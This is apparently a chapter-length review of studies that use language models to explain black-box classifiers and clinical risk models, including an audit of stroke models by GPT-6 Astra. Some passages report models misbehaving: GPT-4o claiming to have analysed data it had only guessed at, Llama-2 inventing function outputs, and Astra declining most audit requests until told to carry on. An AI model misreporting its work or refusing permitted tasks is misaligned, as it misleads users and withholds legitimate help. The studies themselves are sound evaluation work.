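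Language models can also explain single predictions from a short list of examples. Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (*In-Context Explainers*, 2023) made altered copies of one input, as LIME does, and gave 16 of them to GPT-4 with the classifier's outputs. GPT-4 ranked the features by importance, and its rankings were about as faithful as those of several established methods. This is easier than explaining the whole model, because each ranking only has to hold for one input.

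### How a language model runs its own experiments

In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) let the language model choose the inputs. They built a benchmark of 2,275 functions, of which 1,000 operate on numbers, 1,000 on strings of letters and 275 on words or facts. The language model could run each function but not read its code. Because the researchers had written the functions, they could compare every explanation with the correct answer.

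One function measured how closely a word relates to a hidden concept, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 began with six unrelated words: cat, dog, fish, tree, car and house. "Car" scored 0.98 and the others close to 0. In a second batch, of emotions and vehicles, "bicycle" scored 0.41 and "airplane" almost 0. GPT-4 then guessed that the concept was transport and tested different kinds of it. "Bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" almost 0. In the last batch, "motorcycle" and "scooter" scored high, while "helicopter" and "submarine" did not.

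GPT-4 concluded that the function responded to ground transportation vehicles, while the hidden concept was road transport. The answer is close, but it would probably lead a reader to expect a high score for "train", and GPT-4 had already received a low score for it.

It made a worse mistake with a numerical function. The output was 9.7 for low inputs, fell steeply around 5.7 and then stayed at 0.7:

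*f*(*x*) = −4.5 tanh((2π/5.9)(*x* − 5.7)) + 5.2

GPT-4's queries were sensible. It tried the ends of the permitted range and the middle, saw that the output changed somewhere, and then tested every whole number from −50 to 50. The results showed the output dropping from 8.05 at 5 to 1.23 at 7. But GPT-4 wrote that the output fell between −6 and 0. Its code returns 0.7 at 0, where its first batch of queries had returned 9.7.

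This answer would still count as a success. For numerical functions, the benchmark accepts any answer whose average squared error, divided by the average squared output, is below 0.1. GPT-4's code is right over most of the range from −128 to 128 and scores about 0.04. Someone who cared about inputs between 0 and 5 would not consider it a success.

### When given examples did better

Schwettmann and colleagues compared three conditions for functions on words and facts. The language model either chose all its own queries, received ten fixed examples, or received the examples and could then make queries. They scored each description by having another language model use it to pick the one matching item out of three, so guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

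| Explainer | Hidden concept: own queries | Hidden concept: given examples | Hidden concept: both | Factual relation: own queries | Factual relation: given examples | Factual relation: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56% | 89% | 89% | 78% | 74% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39% | 81% | 88% | 37% | 64% | 68% |
| Llama-2-70B | 34% | 61% | 62% | 47% | 44% | 46% |

Given examples were much better than queries for finding a hidden concept because the examples were not a random sample. Two of the ten came from a list of words people had chosen as related to the concept, and the other eight were unrelated. Language models making their own queries tended to start with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a concept as specific as arachnids, and they might never find a word that produced a high score. The comparison therefore shows the value of a good starting point,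 which a hospital's log would provide only if it happened to include patients who triggered the behaviour in question.

The result was different for factual relations, such as the link between a country and its capital. Any country reveals something about that function, so GPT-4 did about as well with its own queries as with given examples, and best with both. Querying did not help Llama-2, and Schwettmann and colleagues found that it often invented a function's output instead of running the function.

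GPT-4 had more trouble with functions on numbers and strings, where it had to write code that reproduced the outputs. It succeeded for 33% of the numerical functions and 23% of the string functions, although its verbal descriptions of the same string functions scored 82% on the three-way test. A vague description can be enough to pick the right item out of three, but nearly correct code can still return the wrong string.

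GPT-4 did not adequately describe 48% of the functions when it chose its own queries. Its descriptions often captured a function's general behaviour but missed exceptions in a small part of the input range. Schwettmann and colleagues had built such exceptions into the functions on purpose. For example, one function returned a country's capital unless the country was in South America, and some numerical functions returned random values within an interval 5 to 20 units wide. The prompt for numerical functions even warned that such an interval might exist.

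The scoring was fairly lenient toward explanations that left out an exception. For factual relations with an exception, at least two of the ten test items came from the part of the range it affected, so an explanation that omitted it could still get most of the items right.

### Watching and querying the same black box

The study by Geng and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison, because the given examples were random. It used three families of black box:

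- *Programs* take a list of whole numbers and transform it. One of the 100 programs returns the third number in the list.
- *Formal languages* are sets of strings that follow a rule. In one of the 46 languages, every string is a run of As followed by an equally long run of Bs.
- *Equations* represent a shopper who compares two baskets of goods. The black box reveals only which basket the shopper prefers.

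The shopper's preference depends on the utility of each basket,

*U* = (*a*₁*x*₁ʳ + *a*₂*x*₂ʳ + … + *a*ₙ*x*ₙʳ)^(1/*r*)

where *x*₁ is the quantity of the first good, *a*₁ is how much weight the shopper gives it, and *r* reflects how easily one good can replace another. The language model knew the form of the equation and had to find the weights and *r*.

In the observing condition, GPT-4o received between 2 and 100 random examples and then described the rule. In the intervening condition, it started with 10 random examples and had up to 50 rounds. In each round, it could submit an input, check whether its predicted output for an input was correct, or stop and give its answer.

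Geng and colleagues compared GPT-4o with *Bayesian inference*, a mathematical procedure for learning from evidence. The procedure starts with a set of candidate rules and gives each a prior probability, usually higher for simpler rules. It then updates the probabilities as examples arrive:

*P*(rule | examples) ∝ *P*(examples | rule) × *P*(rule)

The procedure raises a rule's probability if the rule predicted the examples well. It approximates the best possible use of the evidence as long as the true rule is among the candidates, which the researchers could guarantee because they had built the black boxes. Nobody has a comparable list of candidates for a commercial sepsis score, so the procedure is a standard for judging language models, not a practical replacement for them.

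With only a few examples of programs and formal languages, GPT-4o did better than Bayesian inference, possibly because it drew on prior knowledge. But its scores peaked at about 10 examples and then levelled off, while Bayesian inference kept improving up to 100. The gap between them widened with more examples in all three families. An auditor who gave a language model of that generation a longer log might therefore not have got a better explanation.

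GPT-4o scored higher in all three families when it could make its own queries, and its scores kept rising with more queries. The extra data alone can't explain this, because extra random examples had stopped helping. GPT-4o still scored lower than Bayesian inference. Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1, and querying helped in almost every case.

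A query can settle a question that examples leave open, as one language in the study shows. Its strings contain some As, the same number of Bs and twice as many Cs. From the examples, GPT-4o inferred that the numbers of As and Bs could vary separately. It then tested "ABCCCC", which the black box rejected, and "AABBCCCC", which it accepted. GPT-4o revised its rule to match these proportions and checked it with "ABCC", which the black box also accepted.

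In this family, queries also let GPT-4o see rejected strings, whereas the random examples in the observing condition were always valid. A log of a classifier's predictions normally includes every class, so querying a classifier may offer a smaller advantage.

Querying did not help in a fourth family, where the hidden rule was how many pieces a player must connect to win a board game. To make a useful query, GPT-4o had to set up a board, choose a move and predict the result. Geng and colleagues suggest that these steps made the rule hard to probe, and that each answer revealed little about it. A sepsis score gives a number for every patient, so each query is more informative than one about the board game.

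### How the explanations failed

Two people examined 20 of GPT-4o's worst answers in each family to see why it did badly with random examples. The two main problems were *overcomplication*, which means proposing a rule with unnecessary or unsupported parts, and *overlooking*, which means failing to use the examples properly.

| Family | Overcomplication | Overlooking | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
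| Programs | 17 | 3 or fewer | 3 or fewer |
| Formal languages | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Equations | 4 or fewer | 16 | 4 or fewer |

For the program that returns the third number in a list, GPT-4o proposed that the program sorts the list and then returns the third number. The first example should have ruled this out, because the program returned 5 for the list 97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51, and the third number after sorting is 51.

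The failures on equations looked more convincing. In one case, the true weights were 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, with *r* equal to 0.4. GPT-4o described a method for fitting the equation and claimed to have analysed the data and tested various combinations. It gave weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, with *r* equal to 0.5. According to Geng and colleagues, it had estimated the numbers without putting the examples into the equation. An explainer that can run code, like the one in Liu and Yang's audit, could fit the equation properly.

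Querying helped GPT-4o less as the programs became more complex, but it helped more with the harder equations. Overcomplication was more common for programs and overlooking was more common for equations, so querying may help GPT-4o use evidence it had overlooked more than it helps it drop an overcomplicated rule. However, programs and equations also differ in other ways.

### Better data or better thinking?

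Querying could help because the chosen inputs reveal more, or because choosing them makes the language model reason more about its current guess. Geng and colleagues distinguished between these explanations with a method from research on human learning. They gave GPT-4o a fixed list of the inputs and outputs it had earlier collected through its own queries. Its descriptions were worse in all three families than when it made the queries itself, so the data were not the whole advantage.

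Bayesian inference provided a second check, because it uses all evidence in the same way. GPT-4o's queries did not consistently help it more than random examples did. With GPT-4o's data, Llama 3.3 70B performed about as well as with random examples, or slightly better, but worse than with its own queries.

These results support the second explanation, but they don't show that GPT-4o had to choose the inputs itself. When it made queries, it also stopped at intervals to analyse the evidence and write down its current hypothesis, which it did not do when it received the same data as a list. The extra analysis might account for some or all of the difference. A fairer test would reveal the fixed list a few examples at a time and ask for a revised hypothesis after each batch.

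Another experiment suggests that the analysis mattered. Geng and colleagues varied what GPT-4o did before making queries, with an opportunity to reason once every five queries. Higher scores are better:

| Before querying | Programs | Formal languages | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 43.4 | 24.1 | 34.8 |
| Describe the current hypothesis | 47.6 | 28.6 | 38.8 |
| Write the hypothesis as Python code | 19.2 | 22.8 | 39.9 |
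| Analyse the data freely, then state a hypothesis | 50.8 | 34.7 | 38.0 |

Free analysis raised the score by 3 to 11 points in every family. Writing code helped with equations but more than halved the score on programs. The code here was a way of thinking between queries. Whether the final explanation should be code is a separate question.

For programs and formal languages, a second version of GPT-4o compared each description with the true rule and gave it up to 10 points, a method Geng and colleagues call *descriptive evaluation*. For programs, half the points were for simplicity rather than faithfulness, so a correct but long-winded description could lose marks.

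Another test, *functional evaluation*, had GPT-4o predict the outputs for new inputs directly from the earlier examples, without writing a rule. Its scores followed similar patterns to the scores for written rules on programs, but the two diverged on some formal languages and equations. How well a language model predicts a black box is therefore an unreliable guide to how well it can describe one. Functional evaluation also differs from the reader test for faithfulness, because no explanation passes from one party to another.

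### Do language models learn from each answer?

*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models use each answer to decide what to ask next, as a good experimenter does. Its benchmark contains 96 black boxes of six types, including electronic circuits, ciphers and physical systems. A language model makes a fixed number of queries, then has to predict outputs for new inputs or, in some tasks, solve a puzzle or play a game. It does not have to explain the black box in writing, so the benchmark measures only how well it investigates.

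Of the 19 language models tested, OpenAI's o3 did best overall. It scored above 70% on most of the easy black boxes and about 40% on most of the hard ones. When the number of queries increased from 10 to 20, average accuracy rose by more than 10% for code, circuits and puzzles, but barely changed for ciphers, physical systems and games. The gains are hard to attribute to the extra queries, because the language models also received a second attempt at each test question.

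Yin and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini on circuits and ciphers, allowing 10 queries in each of two conditions. In one, the model saw each answer immediately. In the other, it had to make all its queries before seeing any answers. Accuracy was nearly the same in both conditions, which suggests that the three models made little use of early answers when choosing later queries.

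The models chose their queries poorly. One circuit had eight on/off switches. Although o4-mini got each answer immediately, it began with all the switches off and then turned on each one by itself, in order. Only one of its ten queries had two switches on together, so it learned almost nothing about how the switches worked in combination, and it got every test question wrong.

Gemini 2.5 Pro made a similar mistake with a zigzag cipher, which rearranges the letters of a message, and also scored zero. Four of its ten queries were single letters, which can't be rearranged, and most of the others were short words.

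These results may not conflict with the finding that querying helps, because the two studies made different comparisons. Geng and colleagues compared chosen inputs with random ones, whereas Yin and colleagues let the language models choose their inputs in both conditions and changed only the timing of the answers. The language models also differed. GPT-4o answers without reasoning at length, so pausing between queries may have given it extra time to reason. The three models in the timing experiment can reason at length after all the answers have arrived. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons at length, showed signs of continuing to learn from random examples in the study by Geng and colleagues, although its overall results were not significantly better than those of the other models.

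Changing one feature at a time, as o4-mini did with the circuit, cannot reveal interactions between features. Someone auditing a risk score, such as a sepsis model, might naturally use the same method. To find interactions, the auditor can ask in the prompt for queries that change several features together, or have a program generate them.

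## How well does a current language model explain real prediction models?

The explainers described so far were older language models, and many of their targets were small or artificial. In November 2026, Liu and Yang tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that September, on 32 models built from the records of real stroke patients. Astra's formulas matched the models' outputs closely, and it found nearly every flaw the researchers had planted. But most of the other problems it reported failed a check, and few of the surprising patterns it listed held for later patients.

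### Eight stroke models and 24 flawed copies

The patients took part in the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 people with acute ischaemic stroke in 36 countries between 1991 and 1996. Liu and Yang's models used 25 inputs recorded at enrolment, such as age, blood pressure, level of consciousness and whether the patient had trouble with language. They trained their models on the 11,749 people who enrolled before April 1995 and kept the 7,686 later patients for testing.

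The researchers trained four kinds of model to predict each of two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. The logistic regression included a few smooth curves and two interactions that the researchers chose. The explainable boosting machine could use up to ten interactions. *InterpretML* (2019), which introduced this kind of model, explains that it builds its curves through many small corrections, working on one input at a time in rotation. The other two kinds, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks, can combine inputs more freely.

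All eight models were about equally accurate. In pairs of later patients where only one had the outcome, each model assigned that patient the higher risk about 79% of the time.

The researchers then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy by adding a function δ to the log-odds:

*f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + δ(*x*)

One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup defined by two or three conditions, such as women with hemianopia (loss of half the field of vision). For these patients, δ was −1, which lowers a predicted risk of 50% to 27%. Another copy had an implausible step, with δ equal to +1 or −1 for everyone above a cut-off. In one model, for example, the predicted risk of death dropped for all patients over 78.

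The remaining copy reversed the effect of an established risk factor:

δ(*x*) = −2(*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*ref))

Here *x*ref is the same patient with the risk factor set to a reference value, such as no atrial fibrillation. The difference *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*ref) is the effect of the risk factor. Subtracting it once would cancel the effect, so subtracting it twice reverses it. In the imaginary stroke model from earlier, atrial fibrillation adds 0.8 to the log-odds, so δ would be −1.6 for every patient who has it. The predicted risk for a 70-year-old with atrial fibrillation would fall from 27% to 7%, while the risk for one without it would stay at 14%.

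Reversals also test whether the explainer is relying on prior knowledge. In one copy, for example, the predicted risk of death fell with age.

### Querying invented patients

Astra's only tool ran Python code, which could query the target on a whole table of patients at once. Astra never saw a patient record, so it had to invent patients to test. It audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions. A typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 runs of code.

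The tool added the planted flaw internally and rejected code that might expose it. Liu and Yang also saved all 1,219 pieces of code that Astra ran in these audits, and they found no attempt to look inside a model.

In the prompt, they told Astra the kind of model, the outcome and the meaning of every input. A hospital might know less about a commercial product. They did not mention planted flaws, but they asked for problems of the same three kinds they had planted: a subgroup with the wrong risk, an effect in the wrong direction, or an abrupt step.

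### How closely did the formulas match?

The formula at the end of each audit had to take this form:

*g*(*x*) = *a* + sum of *b* · *x*ᵢ + sum of *c* · max(*x*ᵢ − *k*, 0) + sum of *d* · *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ

The terms with "max" are *hinges*. A hinge is zero up to the value *k* and a straight line after it, so 0.03 × max(age − 75, 0) adds nothing up to age 75 and 0.3 at age 85. A sum of several hinges can approximate a curve. The products in the last sum describe interactions between two inputs.

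Liu and Yang compared the formulas with the targets on the later patients' inputs. Astra's formulas had a mean R² of 0.976. A surrogate of the kind an analyst might fit, with a fixed list of 42 terms and only two interactions, averaged 0.959.

| Target model | R², Astra | R², analyst | Average gap in log-odds, Astra | Average gap in log-odds, analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
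| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 | 0.302 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.126 | 0.186 |

A gap of 0.126 in log-odds is the difference between a predicted risk of 50% and one of 53%. For the neural networks, the average gap of 0.269 would turn 50% into 57%. Both surrogates did worst on the neural networks, although the researchers had expected the trees to be the hardest to describe.

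Astra fitted its formulas to patients it had made up, and they still worked on the mix of patients who enrolled in the trial.

Astra's lead of 0.017 over the analyst is harder to interpret. Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products, and the researchers did not have a conventional program fit a formula of similar length. The extra terms might therefore account for the whole lead.

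The analyst's score also shows that the targets were fairly easy to describe. If 42 terms with two interactions reproduce 96% of the variance, these models mostly add up separate effects. A target in which many inputs interact would be a harder test.

### Finding the planted flaws

A program checked whether Astra had found each flaw. A reported subgroup counted if the patients in both the reported and planted groups made up at least half of the patients in at least one of them, and if Astra estimated the error as 0.5 log-odds or more in the right direction. For a reversal, Astra had to name the risk factor. For a step, it had to name the input, the direction and the approximate cut-off.

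By these rules, Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%). It found all eight subgroups, all eight steps and seven of the eight reversals. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models rather than 72 audits. Allowing for this, Liu and Yang give a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%.

Astra missed the reversed effect of visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in perceiving where things are, in a logistic regression that predicted death. In the original model, the disorder raised the log-odds of death by only 0.29 on average, while the other reversed effects were between 0.44 and 1.75. Most of the planted flaws were large, so the study provides little evidence about how often Astra would catch small ones.

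A rare flaw could still be easy to find. Reversing the effect of unconsciousness in one set of trees changed the predictions for only 1% of patients, but those changes averaged 3.85 log-odds, and Astra found the flaw every time. A log of 100 patients would contain about one such case, but with query access Astra could invent as many unconscious patients as it needed.

The researchers also wrote a script that searched for flaws using only queries, and it found all 24. They knew which three kinds of flaw to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors, whereas Astra had to rely on its own medical knowledge. Even so, an earlier version of the script found no planted subgroups in a trial on simulated outcomes before the audits began, so the researchers changed how it searched.

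Astra designed its own search, but the prompt had named the three kinds of problem. The study therefore does not show whether Astra would find a kind of flaw that nobody had mentioned. If it can, it could be useful to an auditor who does not know what to look for and so cannot write a script to find it.

### Hundreds of other problems

Across the 96 audits, Astra reported 1,132 problems, and a program could check 1,089 of them against the target model. 655 of those (60%) failed the check, whereas Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail.

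To pass, a reported step had to appear in the model's average behaviour as a jump of at least 0.25 log-odds, and a subgroup's predicted risk had to be off by at least as much. A report that an effect ran in the wrong direction passed if the average effect was in fact reversed. Astra often reported something narrower, such as a small jump at one cut-off or the model's behaviour for one type of patient. After seeing the results, the researchers sorted the failed reports by how much truth they contained:

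| Kind of problem | Reports checked | Passed | Real but too small to pass | True only for some patients | Not found in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

By this count, 15% of the checked reports described something the program could not find in the model at all. That figure is less reliable than the 60% because the researchers chose its thresholds after seeing the reports.

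Most of the small steps arose because trees and explainable boosting machines produce outputs that change in steps. A close enough look at either will always reveal jumps. Astra listed an average of 22.5 problems per audit for the boosting machines and 19 for the trees, but only 1.5 for the logistic regressions. Listing these jumps describes the model accurately but answers the prompt poorly, because the prompt defined a problem as something a careful clinical reviewer would want corrected.

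Reports of effects in the wrong direction were the least reliable. Only 22 passed, and the researchers had planted at least 21 of those reversals. When Astra claimed that any other risk factor had a reversed effect, the model's average behaviour almost never supported the claim.

When Astra found a planted flaw, it nearly always put that flaw at the top of its list. This ranking would help an auditor only if the model had a serious flaw, and the auditor does not know in advance whether it does. Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of the original, unflawed models. The first item passed the check in six of these audits, and in 11 it described something the program could not find in the model.

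A program can do much of this sorting, because Astra wrote each report in a form that the program can test with further queries, without patient outcomes. Liu and Yang recommend running these checks before a person reads the list.

### A pattern in the model may not exist in patients

Liu and Yang also asked Astra for every relationship in a model that a doctor would not expect. A made-up example is that high blood pressure matters more in patients who woke up with symptoms. From the eight original models, Astra collected 601 relationships that were not on the list of established risk factors.

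The researchers then tested each proposed relationship on the later patients' outcomes. They fitted a logistic regression with all 25 inputs and the proposed relationship, and counted the relationship as holding if its effect had the predicted sign and a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. They compared Astra's proposals with those from three other sources, including a *regression scan*, a program that searched the training patients' records for strong relationships without using any of the target models. They also repeated the comparison using only proposals that had passed the same test on the training patients.

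| Source of relationships | Proposed | Held in later patients | Passed the test on training patients | Of these, held in later patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 601 | 68 (11%) | 103 | 34 (33%) |
| Regression scan | 101 | 28 (28%) | 82 | 25 (30%) |
| Strongest interactions in the target models | 348 | 35 (10%) | 79 | 18 (23%) |
| Random pairs of inputs | 348 | 20 (6%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |

Comparing 28% with 11% is unfair to Astra because the scan's list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. After the test on the training patients, the two did about equally well. Counting each relationship once per outcome, the scan also found 16 of the 19 Astra relationships that survived both tests.

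Astra's confidence was a poor guide to which relationships would hold in later patients. It assigned each relationship a probability, and the average squared difference between these probabilities and the results was 0.30. Answering 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25.

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still be wrong about patients. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) had Astra explain neural networks trained on 20,000 simulated people with bleeding around the brain. Each person had ten laboratory values, which in some simulations had no effect on the risk of death. The networks in those simulations still learned small effects from chance patterns in the data, typically a change of 0.3 to 0.5 log-odds over the whole range of a value. Astra reported three to eight unexpected relationships per audit and measured them correctly, but they existed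 only in the networks, not in the simulated patients.

Training more networks on the same patients did not remove all such errors. In one simulation, only the third laboratory value affected the risk of death, but three networks trained on different resamples of the data all contained an interaction between the third and tenth values. An auditor might have mistaken this interaction for a real effect because it appeared in all three networks.

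Models trained on real patients contain chance patterns too, and only data on other patients can separate these from real relationships. Even a relationship that holds in those patients does not show that one thing causes the other.

### Would access to the weights have helped?

For the two unflawed neural networks in the stroke study, Liu and Yang ran extra audits in which Astra could make queries and also inspect the *weights*, the learned numbers that determine a network's outputs. The resulting formulas had a mean R² of 0.951, compared with 0.947 from queries alone.

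The weights define the network completely, but working out what they imply takes a lot of arithmetic, which may explain why the difference is small. In their simulation study, Liu and Yang separated the effect of seeing the weights from the effect of being able to calculate. They planted a relationship in most of the simulated datasets. In some, for example, the log-odds of death rose by 0.9 for each unit of the third laboratory value above 6.

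When Astra received the weights as text and had no tools, it recovered the planted relationship in all 12 audits of networks with 353 weights. With 3,457 weights, it succeeded in four of six audits. In the other two, it wrote that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned and instead described how the network behaved near one typical patient. That description was correct for similar patients but misleading for others.

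Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 audits when it had a tool that ran code, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. In some of these audits, the tool provided only the network's predictions, and Astra did as well as when the tool also provided the weights. The weights therefore added little when Astra could already query the network. The comparison does not show how well Astra would do with weights and a calculator but no queries.

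*Weight Oracles* (2026) reports a related result for a much smaller language model, which its developers trained to reproduce the calculations of simple neural networks from their weights. The language model could not learn to chain the calculations together in one go, but it reached 99% accuracy when the developers split them into separate steps and used ordinary code for some of the work.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) tested how much Astra could learn from the weights alone of networks trained to play three new games. Astra could identify where things were on the board, which can be read fairly directly from the first layer of weights, but it mostly missed how the games worked.

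In one unusual case, the weights alone were enough to explain a network. Astra had written a network for the video game Breakout by choosing the weights itself, and only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero. Networks that learn from data are rarely this simple. Without running the network, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, each translated it into a Python program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

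The results on queries are encouraging for hospitals, because an auditor may be able to describe a commercial model well without seeing its weights, if the vendor allows enough queries.

### Other explainers and other networks

The stroke audit is reported in a single preprint and covers one trial and one explainer. No replication appears to have been published by early December 2026. The audit shows that a language model can produce an accurate formula for models with 25 named inputs whose effects are mostly separate. It doesn't reliably estimate how often another language model would find a flaw in another hospital's software. Liu and Yang have released the models, prompts, replies and code, so other researchers can check the scoring and repeat the audits with different explainers.

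Liu and Yang's simulation study suggests that the choice of explainer matters. One network had learned from records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, so it underestimated their risk. Astra identified this group almost exactly in all six audits with the code-running tool. Liu and Yang gave three other GPT-6 models one attempt each. Two found the group but put the age limit at 70, and the third missed the group. Two of the three also reported a bias in a network that had none, although all three had been about as good as Astra at writing formulas.

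The instructions also affected whether Astra attempted the task. With a one-sentence system instruction and no tools, it declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network, often on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. After the researchers added a paragraph telling it to make reasonable choices and carry on, it declined none of 24. They used the same paragraph in the stroke study.

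The closest independent test used a different explainer and a different medical task. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained small networks to decide which radiotherapy requests need a specialist's review. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the four rules a network should follow and asked whether the network followed them. Some networks ignored a rule or applied a radiation limit incorrectly. Others had a hidden trigger that made them pass certain faulty requests without review when the volume of the treatment target fell within a narrow range.

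In the query condition, Opus could submit up to 150 requests in three batches but could not run code. It found the flaw in all five networks with an ignored rule or a wrong limit, and in one of three with a hidden trigger. When it read the weights without tools, it found the flaw in all 15 networks with an ignored rule or a wrong limit, and in one of three with a hidden trigger, but it usually took much longer. Liu and Yang write that querying worked less well than reading the weights in this study. The detection counts offer little support for that, although the query condition covered few networks. Only one of the eleven claims Opus made in the query condition was completely false.

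Opus had more trouble with networks without flaws. Working from the weights, it cleared only two of five without being forced to give a verdict. It wrongly reported a flaw in another and never reached a verdict on a fourth. Working from queries, it cleared the only flawless network it was given. Opus also had written rules to compare each network with, whereas a hospital auditing a sepsis score has no list of what the score should do.

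## Are classifiers easier to explain than models that output numbers?

The stroke models in Liu and Yang's audit predict a yes-or-no outcome, but Astra saw and described their log-odds, which are numbers. Many classifiers return only a label, such as "alert" or "no alert". Labels are easier to predict from a rough description, because a reader can misjudge the number behind a label and still name the right class. But a label gives the explainer less evidence about the target than a number does. There may be no published study comparing the two kinds of output with the same explainer and targets.

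A model can be easier to explain in three ways. It is easier to *infer* if the explainer needs fewer examples to work out how it behaves, easier to *state* if a shorter or vaguer description is enough, and easier to *score* well on if the measure penalizes fewer mistakes. A classifier can be easier than a model that outputs numbers in one of these ways and harder in another.

### One explanation, scored twice

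Imagine a target with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Each can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and all 16 combinations are equally common. The target computes

*f* = 10 + 4*x*₁ − 2*x*₂

and an explanation leads the reader to predict

*g* = 10 + 3*x*₁ − 3*x*₂

The reader knows that *x*₁ raises the output and *x*₂ lowers it, but gets the size of both effects wrong. The error, *f* − *g*, is *x*₁ + *x*₂, so it grows from 0 when both inputs are 0 to 6 when both are 3. Over the 16 combinations, the squared errors add up to 184. The squared distances between the target's outputs and their mean, 13, add up to 400. R² is therefore 1 − 184/400 = 0.54.

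Now suppose the target returns class 1 when *f* is 13 or more, and class 0 otherwise. The reader applies the same threshold to *g* and names the right class for 14 of the 16 combinations, a label agreement of 87.5%. The two mistakes occur when both inputs are 2 and when both are 3. For every other combination, *f* and *g* are either both at least 13 or both below it.

A reader can also score 87.5% without the formula. *g* reaches 13 exactly when *x*₁ is greater than *x*₂, so the sentence "class 1 if *x*₁ is greater than *x*₂" is enough to get that score, although nobody could predict the target's numbers from it.

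Label agreement can also stay the same when predictions improve greatly. Most of the squared error in this example arises because the reader's predictions average 10 and the target's outputs average 13. Adding 3 to every prediction raises R² from 0.54 to 0.90. Label agreement stays at 87.5% because the change corrects two labels and makes two others wrong.

Explaining a model's labels should, in principle, never take more words than explaining the numbers behind them, because anyone who can predict the number can apply the threshold. It may take far fewer. Suppose a sepsis model scores every patient on antibiotics between 55 and 95 and everyone else between 5 and 45, with the exact score depending on dozens of measurements. If the model raises an alert when the score is above 50, "it raises an alert for patients on antibiotics" describes the alerts perfectly, but it doesn't explain why one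 of those patients scored 60 and another 90.

The short description works only for that threshold. If a second hospital set its threshold at 75, many patients on antibiotics would no longer trigger an alert, and no one could tell from the description which ones. An explanation of the score would work for both hospitals.

### Why 90% agreement is not comparable to an R² of 0.9

R² has a baseline built in, which is always predicting the mean, but label agreement does not. The nearest equivalent for labels has the same form as normalised simulatability gain, with a constant answer as the baseline:

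share of errors removed = 1 − (reader's error rate) / (error rate from always naming the most common class)

In the example below, only the threshold changes from row to row. The target's formula, the explanation and the R² of 0.54 stay the same.

| Class 1 means an output of at least | Label agreement | Agreement from a constant answer | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 87.5% | 50% | 75% |
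| 19 | 93.75% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 21 | 93.75% | 93.75% | 0% |

Label agreement is higher in the last two rows, but the explanation is less useful there. At a threshold of 21, a reader using the explanation never predicts class 1, so it is no better than giving the same answer every time. Compared with an R² of 0.54, the labels look easier to explain at a threshold of 13, slightly harder at 19 and impossible at 21.

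How good 90% label agreement is depends on how common each class is. Compared with always guessing the most common class, it removes 80% of the errors if there are two equally common classes, and none if one class covers 90% of the inputs. An R² of 0.9 always means that the reader's squared error is a tenth of what it would be from always predicting the mean.

Even with equally common classes, the two scores do not rise together. Suppose that the target's outputs and the reader's predictions follow a joint bell curve (a bivariate normal distribution), that the reader's errors are unrelated to the predictions, and that the threshold is the average output. A standard formula then links the scores:

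label agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(√R²) / π

| R² | Label agreement | Share of label errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 83% | 67% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 94% |

In this idealised case, an explanation with an R² below 0.5 removes a larger share of the label errors than of the squared error. Above 0.5, it removes a smaller share, because small numerical errors still put some inputs on the wrong side of the threshold. Prose that gives only the direction of each effect is usually too rough to reach 0.5, so it would usually do better on labels than on numbers.

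The choice of baseline can also reverse the comparison. *BELLA* (Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek, 2023) explains single predictions of models that output numbers, and it uses a different score for how well a simple formula matches nearby outputs. The score compares the formula's errors with the errors from pairing its predictions with the outputs at random. It generalises Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between labels, so it allows for chance in the same way for both kinds of output. In the example with a threshold of 13, the score is 0.80 for the numbers and 0.75 for the labels. The numbers look easier to explain on this score, partly because random pairing makes larger errors than predicting the mean, so it is easier to beat.

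### How much one query reveals

Numbers have a clearer advantage when the explainer is trying to infer how the target works. Take the imaginary stroke model from earlier, which computes the log-odds of death as −6, plus 0.06 for each year of age, plus 0.8 for atrial fibrillation. An explainer that knows the effects add up in this way can recover the whole model with three queries:

- A 70-year-old without atrial fibrillation has log-odds of −1.8.
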